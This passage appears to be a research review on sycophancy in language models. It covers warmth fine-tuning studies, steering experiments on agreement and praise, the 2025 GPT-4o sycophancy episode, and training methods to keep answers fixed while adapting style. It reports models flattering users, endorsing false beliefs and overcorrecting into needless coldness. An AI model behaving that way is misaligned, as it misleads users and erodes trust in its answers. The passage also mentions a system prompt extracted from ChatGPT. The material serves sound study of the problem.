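Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control missing from these checks by also training models on the same conversations with their original replies. For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they built a larger dataset of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy for the original replies first and the warm rewrites second.

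| Original replies / warm rewrites | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 points | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the original replies usually did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. The warm replies did clearly more harm only on TriviaQA, in Llama and Qwen. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the harm is a mismatch between long, varied chats and short factual questions.

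That conclusion is too strong for the original study. Its cold models were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy, so a mismatch alone can't explain why the warm ones got worse. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and only 8-billion-parameter models, which may be easier to damage. They scored TriviaQA by exact match, which can mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong. An older version of ChatGPT wrote the original replies, and a stronger model rewrote them to be warmer, so any improvement from the rewriting could have hidden some of the accuracy lost to warmth. A neutral paraphrase by the same stronger model would have been a better control.

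The critique also provides little evidence about belief mirroring. It used multiple-choice questions from Perez and colleagues' test to measure how often models agreed with the user. The models already agreed 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly increase agreement. Shi and colleagues did not add false beliefs to factual questions, so they did not test the finding of 3.4 extra points.

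Their second experiment shows that some warm training does little harm to accuracy. They fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers, and accuracy on the three question sets changed by no more than 3 points. But the models gained less warmth, which may partly explain why accuracy held up. Llama's empathy score on counselling questions rose by 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm ShareGPT replies.

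They also trained Qwen2.5 7B using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. Its accuracy fell by 6 points on TriviaQA, did not change on TruthfulQA, and rose by 2 points on MedQA. This was a single run on one model, but it again suggests that the effect of warmth on accuracy depends on the task and the training method.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the critique, which came out in October 2026. Their article was already more careful than the publicity. In it, the researchers write that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect, whereas the University of Oxford announced that "warmth itself is the cause".

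### Whether the rewrites taught agreement directly

The warm rewrites may have taught the models to agree as well as to sound friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues include "validating language" among the features of warmth, and GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's feelings. A sentence such as "It makes sense that you're worried about the vaccine" can seem to endorse a claim as well as a feeling. If the training data contained many such sentences, the models were partly trained to produce the agreement that the study was meant to test for.

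The instruction to preserve the facts should have limited this, but the researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 warm rewrites. Even if all 50 were faultless, up to 6% of the full set, or about 220 replies, could still have been faulty. A random sample of 50 spread over stories, code, advice and general questions may also contain very few of the rewrites that matter most, which are those where the original reply corrected the user.

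The cold models stayed accurate, which is some evidence that the warm rewriting didn't lose many facts. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost in the warm rewriting would have been missing from the cold replies too. But stripping out the warmth would also have removed phrases like "you're absolutely right", so we can't use the cold models to tell whether the warm replies contained too much agreement.

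A proper check would compare every reply that corrected the user before and after rewriting. Researchers could then repeat the training with rewrites that are friendly but never validate anything. If users' false beliefs still harmed the warm models' answers more, friendliness itself would be a more likely cause.

### Newer models

All five models in the main experiment date from 2024, and developers have since put more effort into reducing sycophancy. GPT-4o had the smallest average gap, but this is weak evidence that better models are immune, because the model made few errors to begin with. Warmth training still raised its error rate on plain questions by half, from about 8% to 12%.

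No study has yet repeated the full warmth experiment on current models. The nearest evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who, instead of making models warmer, told eight recent ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven more often failed to give users appropriate validation. Before this instruction, the models had seldom been too cold.

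Other wordings had a similar effect in a smaller test with four models. A shorter instruction about accuracy made three of them colder, and one that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. Validation and agreement still seem to be linked in current models, at least when a prompt changes their priorities. This doesn't show that making these models warmer would make them agree more, because a model told to focus on accuracy may leave out anything that isn't a fact.

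### Warmth is not matching

A warm model is friendly to everyone, while a model that accommodates style writes differently for different users. Warmth can therefore reduce accommodation. Suppose someone writes, "I am certain that bats are blind. Confirm." A warm model might reply, "I love that you're curious about bats! They can actually see, though." A model that matches the user's style would write, "That is incorrect. Bats can see." The warm reply is much less like the user's message. If the user had been chatty and affectionate, the same warm reply would have matched fairly well.

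Warmth training could therefore have increased or reduced style matching in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, depending on the user. Many of the test messages were plain quiz questions, so a gushing reply probably matched them less closely than the original model's answer did. It is also unclear whether warmer replies matched the sad messages more closely, because a comforting reply complements the user's sadness instead of mirroring it, and the study didn't measure how closely any reply resembled the user's writing.

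The study establishes that training a model on friendlier versions of its replies can change the claims in its replies, even when the rewriter is told to keep the facts the same, so developers can't assume that a change of tone affects only tone. The study also gives moderate evidence that warm training or prompting makes a model somewhat more likely to accept a false belief, though validating language may explain some of this effect. It provides no direct evidence that matching a user's style leads to agreement.

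### An experiment on matching

To test matching, researchers would need to change whether a reply's style fits the user without changing how warm or casual the replies are overall. They could start with conversations from users who write in very different ways and create three versions of each reply, all by the same rewriter and with the same content:

- **Matched:** in the style of the user who receives it.
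- **Swapped:** in the style of a different user, chosen at random.
- **Neutral:** in one plain style for everybody.

The matched and swapped sets would contain equal amounts of slang, formality and warmth, and would differ only in which users receive which style. A model trained on the matched set should learn to adapt to its user, while one trained on the swapped set should learn to ignore the user's style. The neutral set would show how much the training changes answers regardless of style.

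Before the main test, the researchers would have to confirm that the first model matches its users' style more than the second does. They would also need to check every reply that corrects a user, since a rewriter imitating a confident user might soften the correction or copy the user's certainty.

Each model would then answer formal and casual users who assert a claim, assert its opposite or state no view. If matching causes belief mirroring, the model trained on matched replies should have a higher mirroring score than the one trained on swapped replies. If these two models score the same but higher than the neutral model, matching the particular user does not matter, though variety in style may.

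If matching has an effect as small as the 3.4 points that warmth training added, the experiment would need a margin of error of about 3 points or less to detect it. Under the assumptions used earlier for formal and casual users, that means roughly 2,200 independent replies to each version of the message, spread over many claims. An easier first step would be to use system prompts to tell one copy of a model to write like its user and another to write like somebody else.

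## Looking for separate causes inside the model

Training a model to be warm, or prompting it to write like its user, can change much more than its style. Steering is a more targeted method, in which researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies one behaviour, strengthen or weaken it while the model writes, and see what else changes. If a model's style and its agreement with users have separate internal causes, researchers should be able to change either one this way without changing the other.

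### How steering works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its activity at any point in the text is a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a position in space.

To find a direction for agreement, researchers collect two sets of examples that differ only in whether the model agrees with the user. They average the activity over each set and subtract:

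direction = average activity when agreeing − average activity when disagreeing

Anything the two sets share, such as their topics, cancels out. The researchers then add the direction to the model's activity while it writes a new reply:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards agreement and a negative α pushes it away. If the model's answers change accordingly, the direction affects agreement rather than only correlating with it. However, the subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets. If the agreeing examples are also friendlier, adding the direction will make replies friendlier too.

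Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a model's activity had only two numbers. Its warm replies average (5, 2) and its cold ones (1, 2), so the warmth direction is (4, 0). Its agreeing replies average (4, 5) and its disagreeing ones (1, 1), so the agreement direction is (3, 4). These directions have lengths 4 and 5, and

cosine = (4 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (4 × 5) = 0.6

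Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Here, adding the agreement direction also moves the model 3 units towards warmth. Orthogonalising removes that shared part and leaves (0, 4), which no longer moves the model along the warmth direction.

No fixed cosine threshold determines whether two directions count as the same. In a speech model studied in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), two directions for anger, built from different speakers, had a cosine of 0.65. The directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so by this measure two different emotions were almost as close as the same emotion from different speakers.

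### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise. They used nine sets of simple questions on subjects such as arithmetic, which countries cities are in and what Spanish words mean. They independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers seem to represent whether the reply agrees with the user, and the later layers seem to also represent whether the user is right. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

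The researchers then steered three of the models. In the table, the first number is the average change, in percentage points, in the behaviour they were steering. The second is the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
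| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering mainly changed the targeted behavior in all nine cases, though changing praise in Llama also shifted agreement by nearly 8 points. The effects were smaller on harder questions. When users suggested common misconceptions, steering reduced Qwen3 30B's sycophantic agreement only from 49.8% to 45.3%, while its genuine agreement barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.0%.

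This is good evidence that a model can represent praise separately from agreement. It is weaker evidence that the two are unconnected in the model's own replies, because the examples paired praise equally with right and wrong claims, which would have cancelled out any tendency to praise users more when agreeing with them. The researchers also measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are …", so they could have missed a more gushing tone in the answers.

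Praise is also only a small part of style. A reply can match a user's lower case and slang without a single compliment.

### When directions are separate but effects are not

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a less selective effect in Llama 3 8B. The study gave the model opposing claims, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven of the 25 topics, the model usually agreed with both claims, at an average rate of 93%. It also agreed with 96% of correct statements of well-established facts. Steering away from agreement reduced the rate of agreeing with both claims on those seven topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with the correct statements by 14%, making the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round.

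The model's activity differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. This may be partly because Buchan built a single direction from both kinds of agreement and applied it at layer 8. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers hardly distinguish the two kinds.

In the prompt, Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should give its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%. The casual framing may have contributed, but asking a model to take sides could have a large effect by itself.

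How separate the directions are also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the direction for giving way on a fact with the direction for endorsing an opinion. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The role directions had cosines below 0.17 with a direction built specifically for sycophancy, but they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that direction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. In Qwen, random pushes of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. To find out whether a change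 of style affects agreement, researchers therefore have to steer the style and measure agreement, with random pushes for comparison.

### Personality and tone

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or humour. As *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes, the method uses five pairs of instructions, each with one to bring out the trait and another to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, and the vector is the difference in its average activity between the two sets of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says developers can also use these vectors to monitor a model or to flag training examples likely to change its character.

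A persona vector for sycophancy may contain a good deal of style, depending on the instructions used to build it. In one description of a sycophantic character, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls his words "a warm, empty echo of their own thoughts". A vector built from that description would combine warmth, mirroring and agreement, so it couldn't show whether the model itself links them.

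Izawa and colleagues found that sycophancy and tone depend partly on the same components in Qwen2.5 7B. Three attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text, contributed most to all six personas tested, including sycophantic, humorous and passionate ones. Switching off these heads and similar ones in nearby layers weakened the personas but hardly changed the model's score on a knowledge test. However, one head can carry several directions at once, so tone and agreement don't necessarily change together.

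Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a combination of personality traits, for example high flexibility and sentimentality with low inquisitiveness. So far they have only compared the directions for sycophancy and individual traits, in four models of up to 3 billion parameters, and have not tested the combinations by steering. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no overlap with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also overlapped with honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score highly on that trait tend not to flatter others. They plan to vary the language and style of their examples more, since similar wording can make two traits look related.

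Some overlaps may come from stereotypes in the training text. *PERSONA* (2026) gives this explanation for a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable". A model could also have learned that friendly characters tend to agree. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured the agreeableness of 275 characters for models to play, and Kelkar and colleagues report that the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy reached 0.87. But the agreeableness questionnaire included a preference for avoiding conflict, which is close to agreeing.

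### Steering warmth and agreement

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered warmth and sycophancy separately and together, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
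| The same, with orthogonalised directions | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Reducing sycophancy made the model much colder. Making it warmer didn't increase sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that warmth and sycophancy are independent, because warmth rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already high. Orthogonalising recovered some of the lost warmth without increasing sycophancy, though the model remained colder than before steering.

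*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clearer separation. It used stories to build emotion directions in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards happiness, love and pride made replies both warmer and more likely to endorse false or questionable claims. Steering towards compliance (people-pleasing and a need for approval) raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma.

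But the compliance direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the positive-emotion direction in both models. After the researchers removed the shared part, the remaining compliance direction no longer raised sycophancy, and replies stayed warm. The post concludes that this direction lowers sycophancy, but in Qwen the rate fell only slightly, to about 18%. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after the researchers removed its overlap with compliance.

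Some ways of making a model warmer therefore seem to increase agreement. But the same models could stay warm without agreeing more, so a warm tone alone doesn't determine whether a model agrees. Neither experiment tested whether the replies matched the user's style.

### Why training may not keep them separate

Separable directions show that steering can change one behaviour without the other, but ordinary training may still change both. Researchers choose which direction to steer, whereas training adjusts the whole model in whatever way makes the desired replies more likely. If friendly training examples also agree with users more often, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewrites may have done, the model can learn both behaviours.

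Steering can also produce activity that rarely occurs in normal use. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering made replies incoherent but hardly changed scores on a knowledge test. *The Geometry of Yes* points out that a direction that makes a model sycophantic when added may not be what normally makes it sycophantic.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary training in three series of models whose developers had released versions from each stage. Instruction tuning increased agreement with users' opinions in all three, from 71% to 92% in SmolLM3 3B, from 72% to 80% in OLMo 3 7B and from 72% to 85% in Tülu 3 8B. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training then raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

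Style matching seems to change differently. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B matched British spelling less after each of these stages. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that instruction tuning can make a model agree with the user more while matching their style less.

Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to search the training data. They built the direction from pairs of examples that differed only in a final answer of A or B, so differences in tone could not have affected it. In every series, the four highest-scoring datasets were used for instruction tuning. They treat this as suggestive, since a high score doesn't prove that a dataset made the model sycophantic.

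### A direction for matching the user

No published study appears to have compared a direction for matching the user's style with one for agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues list mimicry among the behaviours they did not test.

A direction for casual writing would not be enough, because matching a formal user means writing formally. Researchers would instead need four kinds of exchange:

| | Casual reply | Formal reply |
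|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Matched | Mismatched |
| Formal user | Mismatched | Matched |

Subtracting the average activity in the mismatched exchanges from the average in the matched ones would give a direction for matching. The two sets contain the same number of casual users and the same number of casual replies, so the effects of casualness itself would cancel out. If nothing consistent remained, the model would have no single direction for matching at that layer.

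Agreement, like style accommodation, depends on whether the reply matches what the user wrote. A model could therefore have one general direction for being like the user that affects both its style and its answers. The early layers would be a good place to look for it, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found a general signal for agreement there.

Researchers could add the matching direction while users assert a claim or its opposite, then calculate the mirroring score. They should also add the agreement direction and measure style in a part of the reply unrelated to the claim. If each direction increased both behaviours, and adding random vectors of the same size did not, style accommodation and belief mirroring would probably share a cause inside the model. If each direction increased only its own behaviour, a shared cause would be less likely, at least in the layers tested.

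## Training a model to adapt its style but keep its answers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said in published documents that they want their models to adapt their tone to the user while keeping their facts and values the same. Training a model to do this is harder, because examples and rewards that teach a friendly manner can also teach agreement. Several methods reduce belief mirroring, but researchers have rarely checked whether the model still adapts its style afterwards.

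### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, a model should sound like a colleague by default, but users can change that by writing differently. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the Model Spec lists "Yo! What's up?" as a good reply and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as a bad one. If the user opens with "Hello.", the ratings are reversed.

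Under a separate rule on agreement, the facts in an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The model may empathise with a user's view but should not change its stance just to agree.

OpenAI also gives the two rules different levels of authority. The default tone is a guideline, which a user's own tone is enough to change. The rule against sycophancy has the same higher authority as the rule against lying, and only an explicit instruction can override either. So a user who writes in lower case implicitly asks for a casual reply, but this doesn't permit the model to say that bats are blind.

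One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily style and content can be confused in training. A user complains that their parents grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins "Ugh, parents can be such drama sometimes lol" and suggests sneaking out of the window next time. The reply it prefers acknowledges that the punishment feels harsh, without taking the user's side against the parents. But it is also less casual, so a model trained on this pair might learn to avoid slang as well as bad advice.

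An example about the flat Earth is better because it teaches tone without teaching the model to change its answer. Both replies state that the Earth is round, but the rejected one begins with a stiff apology for being unable to agree.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows more perspective mirroring. In one example, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, and the recommended reply offers to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Because that user has asked for a slant, researchers should exclude such requests from tests of belief mirroring.

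Anthropic takes a similar position in its 2026 constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should act and why. Under this constitution, Claude can adapt its tone and style to the setting, as an actor takes on different parts, but its underlying values should stay the same. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

Models don't always follow these documents. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Model Spec, so they don't show how often the models mirrored users' beliefs. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, another update to the rules in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

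### The GPT-4o episode

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), gives the wording from before and after the Sunday change, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the original system message had unintended effects on the model's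 behaviour.

Style matching does not appear to have caused the sycophancy in this case. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that tested each change separately.

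The Sunday fix also leaves the question open. It removed the instruction to match the user and added one against flattery, so any improvement could have come from either change.

To find out, OpenAI would have needed to run the old and updated GPT-4o with and without the "vibe" line, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the line increased agreement only in the updated model, the new training would have made a previously harmless instruction harmful. That remains possible, since an instruction can be harmless for months and then cause problems with a new model.

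OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its ongoing research on mirroring had not yet become part of that process.

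OpenAI kept working on adapting tone after the episode. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. In January 2026, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context.

### Making the user's opinion uninformative

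An early remedy was to train models on examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They turned labelled examples from public datasets, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative, into true and false claims, then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random. A model that followed the user would be right only half the time, so it had to judge the claim itself.

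Wei and colleagues also removed claims from the training data if the model got them wrong when no user had given an opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, training it on the right answer may teach it to guess.

After a short round of fine-tuning, Google's PaLM models matched the user's opinion between 4.7% and 10% less often on questions about politics and philosophy. All but the smallest model also largely stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums. But the fine-tuning examples had a fixed format and called for short answers, so they could not teach a model how to disagree in a casual or friendly way.

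### Training for the same answer with and without the user's view

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained a model on its own answers. They first recorded how the model answered a question with no hint of the user's view. They then added a hint, such as a wrong answer the user favoured, and trained the model to reply as it had before. In a second version, they also trained the model's internal activity to stay the same.

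Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by similar amounts. Nobody has to write ideal answers, and because the current model generates the targets, training doesn't make it behave more like an older model. However, if the model is wrong about bats when nobody has expressed a view, it will learn to give the same wrong answer when someone has.

This method could also remove style accommodation if the two versions of a question differ in style as well as opinion. Suppose the original question is "Are bats blind?" and the version with an opinion is "are bats blind? im sure they are". If the target for both is the reply to the original question, the model learns to answer a casual user formally. The original should therefore be written in the same casual style, as "are bats blind?", so that only the opinion differs.

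### One training example

The two methods can be combined by using examples that vary both the user's style and the user's belief. For example, antibiotics don't work on flu, because flu is caused by a virus. A casual user who thinks they do could write "do antibiotics work on flu? im pretty sure they do", and a formal user could write "Do antibiotics work on flu? I am fairly sure that they do." Two more messages express the opposite belief by ending with "they dont" and "they do not". The table gives the target reply to each of the four messages.

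| | User thinks antibiotics work on flu | User thinks they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | "antibiotics don't work on flu, it's a virus and they only work on bacteria. rest up and drink loads" | "antibiotics don't work on flu, it's a virus and they only work on bacteria. rest up and drink loads" |
| Formal user | "Antibiotics do not work on flu, because it is a virus and they act only on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of fluids." | "Antibiotics do not work on flu, because it is a virus and they act only on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of fluids." |

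The replies in each row are identical, which teaches the model that the user's view should not affect the answer. Only the style changes within a column, so the model learns to adapt to how the user writes. None of the replies begins with "yes" or "no", since the right opening would depend on the user's view. A developer could later add natural openings such as "yeah, you're right", as long as the rest of the answer stays the same.

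Training requires many such sets of four, and the right answer should be yes in half of them. For example, a set could ask whether antibiotics work on strep throat, a bacterial infection. If the right answer were always no, the model could score perfectly by denying everything. Some sets should also cover topics other than health, or the model may learn to be firm only about medicine.

Preference training also needs a worse reply to compare with each target. For the casual user who thinks antibiotics work on flu, "yeah they'll clear it right up" is as casual as the target but wrong, so comparing the two teaches accuracy. The formal correction is right but doesn't suit this user, so comparing it with the target teaches style. Developers should avoid comparing a formal correction with a casual endorsement, because the model could learn that casual replies are bad. OpenAI's example of the grounded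 teenager has this flaw.

**Friendly disagreement.** Some sets should also vary the user's mood. If the user adds that they feel awful, the target might begin "that sounds miserable" and then give the same facts about antibiotics. The warm rewrites in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment may have contained too few replies that sympathise with the user and still correct them. The data should also include blunt replies that confirm what a blunt user thinks. Otherwise, the model may learn that warmth goes with corrections, which would still link tone to agreement.

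### Scoring style and accuracy separately

In reinforcement learning, a developer could have one judge score a reply's accuracy and another score how well its style suits the user. The obvious way to combine the scores is to add them:

reward = accuracy + style

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A stiff correction about antibiotics gets 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for style. A chatty reply that says "it depends, they might help" gets 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are 1.3 for the correction and 1.4 for the chatty reply, so training would favour the hedge. The developer could instead treat style as a bonus that depends on accuracy:

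reward = accuracy × (1 + style)

The correction still gets 1.3, but the hedge now gets only 0.95. With this formula, a fully accurate reply scores at least 1, a reply that earns half marks for accuracy scores at most 1, and a completely wrong reply scores zero, regardless of style.

Neither formula helps if the style judge gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user. Judge models often confuse warmth with agreement, so the developer should first have the judge score pairs of replies with the same style but opposite answers, and check that both replies in each pair get the same score.

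Adding a new reward also risks weakening the effect of the existing ones, as the GPT-4o episode illustrates. This can happen even if nobody changes the existing rewards, because training depends on the relative weights of all of them. A developer who adds a reward for style should therefore measure belief mirroring again afterward.

Rewarding accuracy and tone together is still mostly a proposal. In a single run, Shi and colleagues mainly rewarded empathy, and the model became slightly more sycophantic and less honest. They suggest that future work should reward empathy and correctness jointly and use reward models that penalise false agreement.

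### Training different tones for different tasks

Shi and colleagues came closer to joint training with a second version of their 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. The tone of the answers varied with the subject instead of being warm throughout. Answers were direct for maths, logic and law (about 40% of the examples), professional for medical and safety questions (29%), warm for requests for emotional support (17%), and firm for the remaining 15%, which tried to elicit sycophancy.

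The table shows how often each model resisted the user's view and how often it was honest under pressure, meaning it didn't contradict the belief it otherwise stated. Each cell gives the rates before training, after training on only warm answers, and after training on answers in varied tones.

| Before / all warm / varied | Resisted the user's view | Honest under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% / 3.7% / 9.6% | 50% / 27% / 42% |
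| Qwen3 8B | 6.4% / 6.4% / 7.9% | 31% / 22% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.3% / 5.6% / 5.6% | 68% / 55% / 62% |

Varying the tone barely changed how often the models agreed with the user. Even the best of them agreed in more than 90% of cases, although the training data contained hundreds of firm answers written to prevent this.

The effect on honesty was larger. Training only on warm answers made all three models less honest under pressure, but hardly changed their scores on ordinary factual questions. Varying the tone avoided some or all of that loss, though Llama and DeepSeek still ended up less honest than before training. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

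The training also lowered some test scores. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32% after training on varied tones, but rose to 50% after training on warm answers. Scores on medical exam questions fell by 2 to 4 points in all three models.

The main limitation for style accommodation is that the tone depended on the subject rather than the user, so a model could follow this policy perfectly and still write the same way to a casual user and a formal one. Shi and colleagues call their method coarse because they assigned one tone to each source of questions, and they suggest choosing the tone for each message instead.

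### Instructions at run time

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effects are harder to predict. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply reduced its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best general-knowledge score of all the prompts and kept its maths score within about 1 point of the baseline.

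For Llama, by contrast, the instruction to be warm everywhere raised the maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also helped it to reason step by step, but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. Even with the best of the eight prompts, one of which explicitly warned against sycophancy, GPT-4o mini was sycophantic in 89% of cases and Llama in 77%.

Newer models follow such instructions better, but can overcorrect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told recent models to put accuracy first, about half of the resulting failures to validate users were severe. Even without the instruction, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, but its responses were too cold in 26% of the conversations where the user deserved some validation, compared with at most 5.5% for the other seven models. A model may therefore score low on sycophancy because it is unsupportive.

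A developer could also use separate models to decide the answer and adapt its style. One model would remove the user's opinion from the message and a second would answer what was left, as in the most effective version of Dubois and colleagues' method. A third would then rewrite the answer in the user's style. The second model would never receive the opinion, so it could not mirror it. This takes three steps instead of one, and the third model might soften a correction while rewriting it. Removing the user's opinion could also remove useful evidence, such as a test result the user mentions to support it.

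Some evidence suggests that developers can adjust a model's style directly as it writes. In *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) constrained a model's choice of words during generation, which substantially raised its language style matching score while keeping the text fluent. They did not have to train the model to please anyone, so style matching can increase without a reward that might also favour agreement. But fluent text can still be wrong, so developers using this method should check that the answers stay the same.

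### What would count as success

A change that reduces belief mirroring may do so by making the model stiff or contrary. The table shows invented results for a model before training and for three attempts to improve it. The convergence ratio is the difference in style between the model's replies to casual and formal users, divided by the difference in style between those users' messages.

| Invented example | Convergence ratio | Says bats are blind: user says they are | User says they aren't | Mirroring score |
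|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| Attempt A | 0.02 | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Attempt B | 0.29 | 2% | 25% | −23 points |
| Attempt C | 0.29 | 8% | 5% | 3 points |

Attempt A nearly eliminated belief mirroring, but the model now writes the same way to everyone. The model from Attempt B still adapts its style, but it contradicts users even when they are right. Only Attempt C did what the developer wanted. Attempt B would rank first on a test that included only users with false beliefs.

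Reflexive disagreement is a risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from confident users' views on contested questions, and steering Llama away from agreement made it less willing to confirm well-established facts. An average mirroring score can hide this problem. A model that mirrors users on politics and contradicts them on medicine could score close to zero, so developers should report the score for each subject.

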